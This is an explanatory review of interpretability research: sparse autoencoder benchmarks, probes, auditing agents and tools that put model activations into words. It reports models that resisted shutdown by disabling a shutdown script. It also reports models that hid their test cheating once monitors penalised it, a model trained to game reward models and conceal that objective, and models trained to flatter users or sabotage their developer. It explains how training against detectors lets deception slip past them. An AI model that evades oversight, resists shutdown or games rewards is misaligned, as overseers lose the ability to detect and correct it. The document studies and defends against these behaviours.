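Developers who have a deception detector may be tempted to train a model until the detector stops responding. If *s(h)* is the detector's score for the activations *h*, training would minimise

$$L_{\text{task}} + \beta\, s(h)$$

where β sets how much the score matters. A model can lower its score by becoming honest or by representing deception in a form the detector does not recognise. The formula rewards both equally.

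Participants in the discussion of Nanda's 2022 list disagreed about this danger. Nanda was sceptical of training against interpretability tools but hopeful about using them for audits, because a model ordinarily gets no feedback on what the tools would show about its thoughts. Others argued that training against the tools could work, because a model would deceive clumsily before it could deceive well, and training could steer it away from deception before it learned to evade the tools. They were more sceptical of audits, because a model that knew about them might learn to act on habit, without any deceptive thoughts when it acted.

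Later evidence supports Nanda's caution. He told Wiblin about an OpenAI experiment in which models wrote in their chain of thought that they were cheating on programming tests. When researchers trained the chain of thought to look good, the models still cheated often but stopped mentioning it. BLOCK-EM, which constrained features inside a model rather than its written reasoning, also stopped working after enough training. *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, suggests that lie detectors could help train models if they kept working when models were trained against them, but concludes that "the research is not there yet". Until then, developers have good reason to keep at least some of their detectors out of training and use them only for audits.

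## What the negative results on sparse autoencoders showed, and who changed course

To detect deception or audit a model from the inside, researchers have to find the relevant concept in its activations. Around 2024, many expected sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to become the best tool for this. Nobody has a list of a model's real features, so researchers could not check directly whether an SAE had found them. In early 2025, several groups instead tested SAEs on tasks that simpler methods could also do.

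Researchers expected sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to help classifiers generalise. A linear probe on raw activations can use thousands of dimensions, so it easily learns spurious patterns in the training data. A probe limited to a few readable features, such as ones for violence or danger, should be less likely to learn these patterns and should keep working when the wording changes. An SAE loses some information when it converts activations into features, but researchers hoped that better generalisation would more than make up for the loss.

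### Harmful requests in unfamiliar wording

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, published a test of this idea. They wanted a classifier that could tell when a user of the chat model Gemma 2 9B was asking for something harmful. To make the task harder, they wrapped some harmful requests in jailbreaks. They made others harmless without changing the text, for example by asking the model only to count the words in it. They trained classifiers on 4,046 prompts and tested how well they generalised to 3,850 prompts from other datasets, with new jailbreaks and new ways of making harmful requests harmless.

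The team measured AUROC, the probability that a classifier gives a randomly chosen harmful prompt a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. A linear probe scored 1.0 on the training data and 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts. A probe on the best single SAE feature could not fit the training data. Probes on about 20 features did well on new prompts of the familiar kind but clearly worse on the unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted. The SAEs had been trained on ordinary text, so the team trained them further on conversations, but this closed only about half the gap.

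The linear probe performed so well that SAEs could not have beaten it by much, but they could have matched it. To find out what the SAEs were missing, the team trained linear probes on SAE reconstructions. These probes scored about 0.002 lower in AUROC than probes on the original activations when the prompts were familiar and 0.048 lower when they were unfamiliar, so the reconstructions had lost information that mattered mainly when the wording changed.

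SAEs did help the researchers clean their data. One of the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks, and it separated them only because the harmful examples contained no questions. The team removed this clue and others like it before the main comparison, so the linear probe could not learn them. The scores therefore understate how useful the SAEs were, although the researchers think they could have found the clues without SAEs.

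### Probing with poor data

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, looked for an advantage across 113 datasets. One task was to tell whether a headline had appeared on a newspaper's front page, and another was to tell whether one sentence followed logically from another. They used Gemma 2 9B and repeated the main experiments on Llama 3.1 8B. For each task they ranked the SAE's features by how differently they responded to positive and negative examples,

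$$\Delta_i = \left|\, \overline{f_i}^{\,\text{positive}} - \overline{f_i}^{\,\text{negative}} \right|$$

where each bar is an average over the training examples, and trained a probe on the top 16 or 128. The competition was logistic regression, which is an ordinary linear probe, and four other standard classifiers, all using the raw activations.

The researchers asked whether SAE probes would help someone who already had those five methods. For each dataset, they picked the best method on validation data, once with SAE probes among the candidates and once without, and compared the two choices on separate test data. Validation scores were unreliable when the labels were wrong or the test data had shifted, so in those cases the researchers compared an SAE probe directly with logistic regression.

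| Condition | How the researchers created it | Effect of using SAE probes |
|---|---|---|
| Good data | Up to 1,024 examples, balanced | Slightly worse |
| Scarce data | As few as 2 examples | No average gain |
| Unbalanced data | 5% to 95% of examples positive | No average gain |
| Wrong labels | Up to half the labels flipped | No average gain |
| Shifted data | Another language, altered names or harder versions of the task (8 datasets) | Often worse |

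An SAE probe can fail on shifted data. For example, one feature detected the phrase "living room" in English text with an AUROC of 0.99, but scored only 0.64 when the researchers translated the text into French. Its description, "mentions of living rooms", did not indicate that it was mostly limited to English.

Anthropic researchers had reported in 2024 that SAE probes slightly outperformed ordinary ones at detecting biology-related misuse. They had taken each feature's highest value anywhere in the prompt, while Kantamneni and colleagues read only the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues adopted the Anthropic method, the share of datasets on which SAE probes won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. But when they gave the ordinary probes a comparable advantage, by letting them learn which tokens to attend to, the share fell to 8.7%. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a forum post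 about the project, describes several similar reversals. For example, SAEs seemed to win on some very noisy datasets, but only because the researchers had picked the best method by test score.

The most favourable results again came from inspecting data. One feature seemed to respond to ungrammatical sentences, and it was often active on sentences that a well-known grammar dataset labelled grammatical. The researchers had three language models judge 1,000 sentences, and the majority verdict differed from the dataset's label in 25% of cases. On those sentences, the single feature was considerably more accurate than logistic regression. The researchers could also find the mislabelled sentences by examining logistic regression's mistakes, but the SAE made this easier because the public website Neuronpedia already had descriptions of the SAE's features.

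### Steering and the problem of labels

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), by a team based at Stanford, tested steering as well as detection. It used 500 concepts for each of four layers, two in Gemma 2 2B and two in Gemma 2 9B. The concepts came from the published descriptions of the SAEs' features, so every concept had a feature that supposedly matched it. The supervised methods could learn each concept from 144 examples written by language models.

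In the steering test, a language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 for how well it included the concept (*C*), followed the instruction (*I*) and read as fluent English (*F*). The score was the harmonic mean,

$$\text{score} = \frac{3}{\frac{1}{C} + \frac{1}{I} + \frac{1}{F}}$$

which counts as 0 if any rating is 0. An answer that mentions the Golden Gate Bridge in every sentence but ignores the question therefore earns nothing.

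| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, the team's new method | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| SAE feature, chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature, chosen with the examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
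| Counting words | 0.914 | not tested |

The detection scores are weaker evidence against SAEs than they appear. When Wu and colleagues chose a feature using the labelled examples instead of its description, the SAE's score rose from 0.695 to 0.917. Much of the failure therefore came from the descriptions, which a language model had written. The test was also easy enough that a classifier that only counted words, with no access to the model's activations, scored 0.914, so the results provide little evidence about which method best reads a model's internal state.

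Better selection did not help steering, where SAEs stayed far behind prompting. Prompting has an unfair advantage in this test, because developers train chat models to follow instructions. It also can't always replace steering. Anthropic could hardly have prompted Claude Sonnet 4.5 to stop noticing that it was being tested, because the instruction would have mentioned the test. But steering with the difference between two sets of average activations also worked better than steering with an SAE feature, and it needs no SAE.

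Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that AxBench used the wrong features. They relabelled the features of Gemma 2 9B's SAEs using posts from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, where users tag their questions with topics such as "baseball". They looked for features that were active on posts with a given tag and rarely on others, discarded those with little effect on the model's output, and kept the 50 best matches. They also tuned the steering strength separately for each feature. On several of the site's forums, the features steered about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, though still less well than prompting. The comparison is generous to SAEs because the researchers kept only concepts for which they had found a good feature, whereas a user usually starts with a concept that may not have one. Jørgensen and Hansen describe feature steering as "controlled damage"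 to the model and see it mainly as a research tool.

A larger study supports their view that the choice of feature matters. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, trained 90 SAEs on three models and measured how readable each one was and how well it worked for steering. The rank correlation was 0.298, which means that the more readable of two randomly chosen SAEs was also better for steering about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Wang and colleagues then selected the features that most changed how confidently the model predicted its next token. This raised steering scores by an average of 52.5% over the best earlier selection method, but the correlation with readability disappeared, which suggests that the features that steer best are not the ones people find easiest to describe.

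### Readable features from random networks

Researchers had often defended SAEs by pointing to how readable their features were. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues tested whether readability shows that an SAE has found something the model learned. They trained SAEs on language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies of those models with randomized weights, then scored the features' readability with a test much like the one Cunningham and colleagues had used. In many settings, features from the random networks scored about as well as features from the trained ones.

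A random network cannot have learned any concepts, but its activations still preserve patterns in its input, such as which words appear, and an SAE can find them. Heap and colleagues did find a difference that the scores had missed. In trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, which suggests more abstract concepts, while in random networks they mostly responded to only one token or a few. SAEs do find learned structure, but an average readability score does not show how much.

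Such averages can also mislead. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues describe a hypothetical SAE in which most features each detect one particular pair of words, while a few unreadable features are always active and account for most of the reconstruction. This SAE would get an excellent average score despite explaining almost nothing, so they recommend weighting each feature's score by how often the feature is active.

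Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, moved the random numbers into the SAE itself. In one version, the directions of the dictionary items stayed exactly as they were before training. In another, training could move them, but only within a limited angle of their random starting points. On Gemma 2 2B, the versions with random parts came close to fully trained SAEs:

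| Measure | Best random version | Fully trained SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance explained | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Readability | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Detecting a concept with one feature | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Editing one fact without changing others | 0.73 | 0.72 |

"Random" is a generous description of the version with limited movement, which produced most of these scores. The researchers let each direction move until its cosine similarity to the starting point had fallen to 0.8, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. If *r* is the random start and *t* is any perpendicular direction, both of length 1, training can reach

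$$d = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,t$$

Gemma 2 2B's activations have 2,304 dimensions, so a random direction is almost perpendicular to any given feature, with a typical similarity of about 0.02. Training can raise that to about 0.6, so the directions can still learn a lot. When the researchers froze the directions completely, explained variance fell to 0.58 and the editing score to about 0.6. The experiment still shows that these measures cannot be used to tell a good dictionary from a much worse one.

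Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial activations from 3,200 known features in a space of 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. Some features were common and others very rare, as in language. They set each SAE to the correct number of total and active features, which no researcher knows for a real model. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, almost all of them common. The fourth, TopK, which keeps only a fixed number *k* of the strongest features for each input, recovered 43%.

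When the researchers made all the features equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. The other three designs recovered almost none but still explained about 67% of the variance. This suggests that the choice of SAE design matters a great deal, and that comparing reconstruction is a poor way to choose one. The artificial features were independent of one another, unlike real concepts, so the percentages may not carry over to language models. Korznikov and colleagues describe their findings as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs rather than of SAEs themselves.

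### Different features from different starting points

A random "seed" determines the weights an SAE starts training with. If a model has one true set of features, SAEs trained from different seeds should find the same ones. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), Paulo and Belrose paired the features of two SAEs and counted a pair as shared if its directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Two SAEs with about 131,000 features each, trained on the same layer of Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of them. On the much smaller Pythia 160M, the figure was 42%.

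Training more SAEs reduced the share of unmatched features only slowly. With nine SAEs on Pythia, about 35% of the features in any one of them appeared in none of the other eight. Many of these features were quite interpretable, so a single SAE probably misses a lot that a researcher would want to see. Larger dictionaries shared fewer features. SAEs with the older sparsity penalty, which increases with the strength of each feature, shared more features than TopK SAEs did. But TopK SAEs recovered far more of the true features in Korznikov's artificial data, so stability and accuracy need to be tested separately.

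Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, examined what the unstable features do. They trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and found that most features reappeared either in nearly every run or in almost none. Removing stable features damaged the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions much more than removing unstable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable features because those were less active. The unstable features mostly responded to punctuation, capital letters and fragments of words. They also lay in roughly the same region of activation space in every run, as if each SAE had divided that region differently.

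This makes the instability less worrying for common behaviour in a small model. Gerasimov and colleagues also pooled the features of several SAEs and built a more stable SAE from those that recurred most, without losing reconstruction quality. But a safety researcher may care most about a rare feature, which would have little effect on average predictions even if it mattered a great deal when active.

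### Three readings

These results could mean that current SAEs are weak, that the tasks suit simpler tools, or that dividing activations into a list of directions is a mistake. Each explanation has different consequences for research.

The best evidence that current SAEs are weak comes from artificial data. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) tested how well SAEs and linear probes detected features that were known to be present. The probes achieved an average F1 score of 0.974 (F1 balances false alarms against misses), while the best SAE reached about 0.88. Every target was a true feature by construction, so neither an absent concept nor an overly complicated one can explain the SAE's lower score. If weak SAEs are the main problem, better designs should solve it. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) found that paraphrasing a text can switch off TopK features that look readable, because other features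 push them just below the cutoff. The problem mostly affects rare features, and the paper reduces it with a training method that keeps the ranking of features steady across paraphrases. But the record of earlier designs is discouraging, since Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight released between 2023 and 2024 and found no significant improvement in probing.

A commenter on the probing researchers' post argued that the tests suited simpler tools, and that even a perfect SAE might have lost. A model may have no single feature for "this sentence follows from that one", or may represent it at a layer the researchers didn't test. A linear probe can still combine hundreds of weak clues, while an SAE probe has to work with a few features. The commenter thought SAEs were mainly for discovering things nobody was looking for, which these tests did not measure. Someone who replied agreed that the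 results matter little to people who want only discovery, but said that SAEs are much less useful in practice if they capture the model's own concepts and not the ones people care about.

DeepMind's researchers considered the same possibility for harmful intent, which may depend on the judgement of whoever labelled the data. But if it does, it is odd that a linear probe generalised so well. The argument about tasks is strongest where researchers have labelled examples and know what they want to detect, because they then have little need for a method that works without labels. It cannot explain the results on *SynthSAEBench*, where the SAE had exactly the right kind of target.

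The most radical explanation is that a list of directions is the wrong description of what a model represents. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) proposes that many concepts lie on curved surfaces. Suppose a model places the twelve months around a circle. One SAE might cover the circle with four features and another with seven, and both would be right. That would explain why different seeds give different features, and why steering with a single feature works badly, since pushing along a straight line takes the activations off the circle. On this view, researchers should interpret groups of features together, and many of the negative results come from interpreting features individually. Gerasimov's finding that unstable features share a region fits this view well.

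*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) keeps the idea of sparse features but questions how SAEs find them. An SAE computes the strength of each feature in one quick step, whereas classical sparse coding searches for the best combination of features for each input. In a small artificial example, the training data paired concept 1 with 2 and concept 2 with 3, but never 1 with 3. The SAE failed on the missing combination, even when the researchers gave it the right answers in training, while sparse coding recovered all three concepts. Linear probes can also fail on new combinations when there are more concepts than dimensions, so they are not always a safe replacement for SAEs.

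The present evidence suggests that most of the failures with known concepts happened because the SAEs were weak. The seed experiments are a bigger problem for the hope of finding a complete list of features, which Olah's safety claims would depend on. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives one useful way to divide up a model's activations rather than the set of features the model truly uses.

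### Google DeepMind's change of priorities

DeepMind's case is the best documented, because the team published its reasons alongside its results. In March 2025 Smith and colleagues wrote that they were giving basic SAE research a lower priority. They called their own probing results "disheartening" but did not think those results alone justified the change. They also cited Kantamneni's and Wu's results, and an experiment in which suppressing SAE features worked less well than existing methods for making a model forget dangerous biology. Most of the SAE successes that included a fair comparison were in narrow settings, such as stopping a model from writing regular expressions, a notation for text searches. The team reasoned that if SAEs were a big step forward, it should not be so hard to find tasks where they beat other methods.

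This evidence was less independent than it might appear from the number of papers. Nanda and Rajamanoharan co-wrote the probing study, with Nanda as senior author, and both also worked on DeepMind's own test. AxBench came from a separate group, although its researchers thanked Nanda for advice on choosing SAE features.

The team speculated that the field had invested too much in SAEs, but still recommended them for investigating strange behaviour and faulty datasets. In the same post, it described a way to train SAEs so that fewer features are active too often. It wanted researchers to look for the causes of known flaws instead of trying to improve reconstruction. The team itself planned to study reasoning models, models deliberately trained to deceive, and the differences between versions of a model.

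Google DeepMind later released Gemma Scope 2, a successor to its public collection of SAEs for the Gemma models. The release is consistent with the March decision, because the team had said it would keep SAEs as one of its tools, and publishing them for others to use does not require making their improvement its main research programme. By December 2025 the team had gone further and given up on complete reverse engineering, partly because SAEs still left reconstruction error.

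### The other groups

Anthropic kept using SAEs after the negative results appeared, including in the audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, and described a new variant in June 2026. Lindsey said the team later moved away from full decomposition partly because it was difficult, which is close to what SAE critics had argued. Lindsey's other reasons concerned newer tools and changes in the models. The 2025 benchmarks came before this move, but that alone does not show that they caused it.

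OpenAI's researchers introduced the TopK design and applied it to GPT-4 in 2024. In November 2025, Gao's team published its weight-sparse models, designed to avoid overlapping concepts instead of separating them afterwards. That aim would be a reason to train such models even if SAEs did well at probing, so the timing is again weak evidence that the team was responding to the benchmarks.

Goodfire first adapted its SAEs to practical use, putting steering performance ahead of some other qualities in its releases by early 2025, according to *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*. Its researchers have since worked on parameter decomposition, an alternative to SAEs that also addresses an older complaint that SAEs reveal little about how a model computes. Cammarata has argued that most neurons are readable without an SAE.

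Academic researchers responded differently to the negative results. Kantamneni and Engels concluded that anyone who wants to keep improving SAEs in their current form should first find applications where SAEs outperform other methods. They still thought a more ambitious version might be worth pursuing, because many scientific advances took years to become useful. Engels later co-wrote DeepMind's announcement of its pragmatic approach. Others, including the groups of Wang and of Jørgensen and Hansen, responded by looking for better ways to choose features. Much of the 2026 research was still about SAEs, but it focused on whether their features were stable, accurate and useful, which better reconstruction had not guaranteed.

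## Simple baselines as the test of progress and of new methods

Sparse autoencoders looked more successful before researchers compared them with linear probes. Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, wants the field to seek out such comparisons. In *Downstream applications as validation of interpretability*, an essay based on an August 2024 talk, Marks describes two ways an interpretability result can disappoint. It may be an illusion, like the saliency maps that looked just as convincing when researchers computed them for an untrained network. Or it may be true but useless, like Marks's hypothetical finding that a rounding problem makes GPT-2's representation of "tough luck" 1.00001 times too large.

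Important findings can also fall far short of a goal. Some neuroscientists have long hoped to produce a truth serum, but as far as Marks knows, nothing they have discovered has led to one that works better than alcohol. Someone who looked only at the discoveries could not tell how close the neuroscientists were to that goal.

Marks's remedy is for interpretability researchers to beat other methods "in a fair fight" on a task whose goal does not mention interpretability. Making a model more honest is such a task, but finding the circuit for a behaviour is not, because only interpretability could do it. A researcher whose honesty method uses examples of honest answers should also try telling the model to be honest, putting the examples in its prompt, and fine-tuning it on them. The task can be artificial and can forbid options such as collecting new data, as long as every method follows the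 same rules.

Stephen Casper similarly argued on the podcast AXRP (2023) that engineering applications help researchers tell whether the field is making progress. Google DeepMind's team reached this view after spending much of 2024 on SAEs. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team improved the SAEs' reconstruction but could not say what a lower reconstruction error would allow anyone to do. It now wants to judge even ambitious reverse engineering by results on tasks, whereas Gao would measure the quality of the explanation itself. Barez, Haklay and colleagues argue in a position paper that the field lacks good evaluation criteria more than it lacks methods, and that it should ask whether a finding helps people make concrete decisions outside interpretability.

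### What to conclude when a baseline wins

A simple baseline later roughly matched one of Marks's own methods. The task was to predict people's professions from short biographies without relying on gender, using training data in which gender and profession always went together. Marks and colleagues found units inside a language model that seemed to represent gender and ablated them while training the classifier. They called this method SHIFT. Marks later learned that deleting gendered words from the biographies and training an ordinary classifier worked about as well. Marks will worry that SHIFT is just "fancy token deletion" until someone finds a task on which SHIFT succeeds and deletion fails.

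In a discussion of DeepMind's negative SAE results, Marks drew two lessons from cases like this. The task was easier than researchers thought, so success on it is weaker evidence for the method. Fewer tasks need interpretability than they thought, so the field as a whole matters less.

How much weight each lesson deserves depends on which baseline succeeded. Kantamneni and colleagues found that ordinary probes could expose the same dataset flaws as SAEs, which mostly shifts credit from one interpretability method to another, whereas a success for text search counts against the whole field. Marks also classes a linear probe as ordinary machine learning if researchers use it only to sort examples and never study its direction. By that standard, DeepMind's probing results counted against interpretability in general. One of the DeepMind researchers replied that they still counted against SAEs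 in particular, because an SAE that had found the right concepts should have performed nearly as well as the probe.

In a follow-up, *Principles for picking practical interpretability projects*, Marks advises using standard machine learning for problems that researchers can easily detect from a model's behaviour. Marks argues that most of interpretability's value lies in cases where no available data isolates the thinking that researchers want to control. For instance, if the user is right in every training example, the data cannot distinguish a model that says what it believes is correct from one that says what it expects the user to believe. A commenter doubted that such cases would arise often, since anyone willing to put a lot of effort into interpretability could create the missing data instead. SHIFT was useful only because the rules of its task forbade creating that data, so the objection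 applies equally to the rules and the method.

### The models that resisted shutdown

DeepMind's team used the simplest methods available to investigate why AI models sometimes resist being shut down. In the experiment, a model solved math problems on a computer and ran a command to get each new one. The researchers warned it that requesting the next problem would trigger a shutdown before it had finished the set. The model could disable the shutdown script, which was stored on the same computer. Some did, in some cases even after the researchers had written "please let us shut you down".

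Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes kept working on problems instead of allowing itself to be shut down, which looks like a drive for self-preservation. Examining the model's internals would have taken a lot of resources, so the researchers first read its chain of thought. Gemini appeared confused because it could not both finish the problems and allow the shutdown. When the researchers rewrote the prompt to say that shutdown took absolute precedence, Gemini complied every time.

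Gemini's behavior under the rewritten prompt is better evidence than its chain of thought, which may not reflect what drives the model. The result counts strongly against the idea that Gemini was determined to keep running, though it does not rule out a slight preference for carrying on that matters only when instructions conflict. Rewriting the prompt also took far less work than a study of the model's internals.

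### The hidden-objective game

Unlike Gemini, the model in Anthropic's 2025 auditing game had learned to hide its reasons, but three of the four teams that investigated it still found its secret objective.

The objective involved reward models, which are programs that score a model's answers during training in place of human raters. The researchers first trained the model on documents about an invented University of Oxford paper that listed 52 biases all reward models supposedly share, such as giving higher scores to recipes with chocolate and lower scores to answers that advise people to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these biases and conceal that it was doing so. One of the invented biases was that reward models give very low scores to answers that admit such flaws, so hiding the objective was also a way of pursuing it.

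Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt the model from Llama 3.3 70B. Training it on some of the biases also made it act more often on five they had left out of the training. This suggests it had learned a general aim of pleasing reward models, not just a list of habits.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026), a later Anthropic study, concludes that earlier success in the game depended crucially on access to the training data. Anyone who could search the data by meaning could find the documents about the invented paper. Marks, who led the original study, called such a search a good baseline and drew almost entirely the second lesson from it, that interpretability is needed less often than expected.

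Anthropic then had AI agents play the game, because people can play it only once. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that a single agent won 13% of the time and often failed because it fixated on an early idea. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the win rate to 42%. Interpretability tools and text search were key to winning. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that the SAE helped only if its own training data included the documents about the invented paper, so it may have worked largely as a complicated search tool. Anthropic had also used the game while developing the agents, which may have inflated the 42% win rate.

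Methods that only query the model did poorly. In the original game, asking the model to continue a third-person passage about an assistant's odd behaviour revealed information about the biases in 11.4% of samples, but this almost never worked in Sheshadri's replication. An SAE trained on ordinary conversations contained a feature that was active when the replica acted on several of its biases, for example by adding the populations of countries in brackets. It also responds to chemistry and technology. Nobody has tested whether this feature would have led an auditor to the objective.

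### Fifty-six models to audit

A single model is a narrow test. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models for *AuditBench*, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could make ten guesses per run and succeeded if any was right.

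| Tools added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing plain text, with a second AI model writing the prompts | 58.0% |
| Having the model write the user's next message, with the same help | 53.2% |
| Supplying the start of the model's answer, with the same help | 51.6% |
| Any of these three techniques without the help | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Summaries of automated test conversations | 30.9% |
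| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

Honesty steering did harm because steered models often reported faults they didn't have, and the agent pursued these false leads. SAEs and the logit lens helped little overall but could still help in particular cases. On one model, the agent found a hidden scepticism about AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs without extra tools, in 8 with SAEs, and in 15 by supplying the start of the answer with help from the second model.

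This comparison measures how well the researchers packaged each tool as well as what the tool can detect. The three best techniques added nothing until another model wrote varied prompts for them. When the agent had text completion without those prompts, it never used the tool in two thirds of runs. A more capable agent might also make better use of interpretability tools. In one case, SAE features from a model that cheated on programming tests pointed to competitive programming, but the agent asked only generic questions about coding.

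Audits have also worked on models that were not trained to conceal their sabotage. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) reports a blind test of Anthropic's pre-release procedure, in which a person working with an auditing agent identified all three models trained to sabotage the company and flagged neither of two harmless ones. Catching such overt saboteurs is a minimum standard for auditing methods.

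### When a new method is worth building

The DeepMind team advises researchers to develop a new method only where standard ones have failed, and to start by finding out why they failed. Which method takes the least effort depends on what already exists, so a tool that takes a lot of resources to train also counts as a standard method if someone has already trained it and made it easy to use.

Auditing meets the team's condition, since existing tools often miss what a model hides. A recent approach is to train a language model to describe activations in words. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, built models that take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them. The researchers put a placeholder in the oracle's prompt and add the activation *v* to the oracle's own activation *h* at that point:

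$$h' = h + \lVert h \rVert \frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

The formula scales *v* to the same length as *h*, so activations from any layer have comparable strength. The training questions all have known answers, and they include questions about the instructions given to the original model, yes-or-no questions about a text, and prompts to predict the words before or after the activation. About a million examples were enough, and training an oracle for a model with 70 billion parameters took 90 hours on a single advanced chip.

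The oracles did well on secrets that never appear in the text. In one test, each model gives hints about a word such as "moon" without writing it. An oracle named the word 21% of the time, against 4% for the best earlier method that used internals. In another test, in which models follow encoded instructions without revealing them, the oracle scored 59% and the earlier method 52%. On a fourth task, identifying what fine-tuning had changed in a model, the oracle matched a specialised method without the careful tuning that method needs. The oracles equalled or beat every earlier interpretability method on all four tasks, and they equalled or beat the best method of any kind on three. On the other, a secret-keeping task, they did worse than simply making the model complete a user's message that began with words like "The secret is".

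Natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced in May 2026, need no questions with known answers. One copy of the model, the verbaliser, turns an activation *h* into a short text *z*. A second copy, the reconstructor, tries to recover the activation from the text alone. Training minimises

$$\text{average of } \lVert h - R(z) \rVert^2$$

where *R(z)* is the reconstruction. Untrained copies produce nonsense, so the researchers first trained both on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5. At that stage the reconstructions accounted for 30% to 40% of the variance in the activations. Reinforcement learning, which rewarded the verbaliser for texts that led to accurate reconstructions, raised this to between 60% and 80%.

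Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) returned to the hidden-objective game with new agents to test whether an NLA was worth the trouble. Agents with no training data won 12% to 15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% without one, even with other interpretability tools. Agents that could search only the early training data, which contained the documents about the invented paper, did well without an NLA, and adding one didn't help. Agents with all the training data did worse than these because they looked for the problem mainly in the later stages of training.

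This is the kind of win Marks asks for, since the NLA helped most when the cheap method was unavailable. But the win rate is low, and the source of the information is unclear. The researchers made the verbaliser from the model they were investigating, so its weights already encoded information about the invented paper. It may have recalled the paper from an activation related to reward models, even if the activation contained much less. The clue would be useful to an auditor either way, but it would be a mistake to treat the text as an exact transcript of the model's thoughts.

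NLAs also helped in a real audit of an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The NLA texts suggested that, long before answering, the model represented the user as a native speaker of that language. This led the researchers to faulty training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language. An activation oracle could have confirmed the suspicion, but only if someone had thought to ask about the user's native language.

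### Monitoring, and the cost of a sentence

Linear probes are hard to beat for monitoring a deployed model, because a monitor has to keep up with everything the model writes. A probe needs only one multiplication for each number in an activation. An NLA writes about 500 tokens to explain one activation, using a model as large as the original. Explaining every token of a text would therefore take roughly 500 times as much computation as generating the text. Training an NLA also takes a lot of computation. For a model with 27 billion parameters, the reinforcement learning alone took a day and a half on 16 chips.

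Anthropic now uses tools that turn activations into text for monitoring. Unless these tools take much less compute than the NLAs from May, the company must apply them selectively, for instance to cases that a probe has flagged.

NLAs have not yet been properly compared with simpler methods for detecting evaluation awareness, one of their most publicised uses. Their texts indicated that Claude recognised a test on 26% of problems in a popular coding benchmark, compared with less than 1% of real conversations. These measurements also changed as expected when the researchers steered the model or made the tests more realistic. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that a probe, or simply asking Claude whether the conversation was a test, might do the same job. They prefer the NLA because a model might answer the question dishonestly, or work out the answer only when asked. These are good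 reasons to expect an NLA to do better, but the researchers did not test this.

### How the translators invent things

Both tools produce fabricated claims. For the opening of a rhyme about a man and a carrot, an NLA produced the quotation "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the text. Its errors are usually related to the subject. For a passage about Korean history, its output included a royal chronicle that the passage did not mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about details, and that a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred across neighbouring tokens. They could check only claims about the text, because there is no comparable record of the model's internal reasoning.

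The rate of false claims stayed roughly level during training even as reconstruction improved, and the quality of the writing declined. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) attributes the false claims to the training, which rewards a text for picking out the right activation, something a false description can do. Similarly, a guest told to look for "the doctor by the window" may find the right person even if she is a lawyer.

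Activation oracles have a different weakness, because the question suggests what answer to make up. Karvonen and colleagues found that their oracles often guessed wrong and answered even when they had little information. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp, 2026) compared five ways of estimating how far to trust an answer. The best method lists the possible answers in advance and has the oracle score each one, so it is little help to an auditor who does not yet know what to look for.

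*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns that an oracle may also get the right answer by reconstructing the surrounding text from the activation and answering from that text. In that case, an ordinary language model with the transcript would do as well. Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) make this reconstruction an explicit step in *Faithful Activation Verbalization*. Their method recovers a text from the activation, which researchers can inspect, and a separate model then answers questions about that text. This makes errors easier to catch, but researchers still need to compare the method with reading the transcript.

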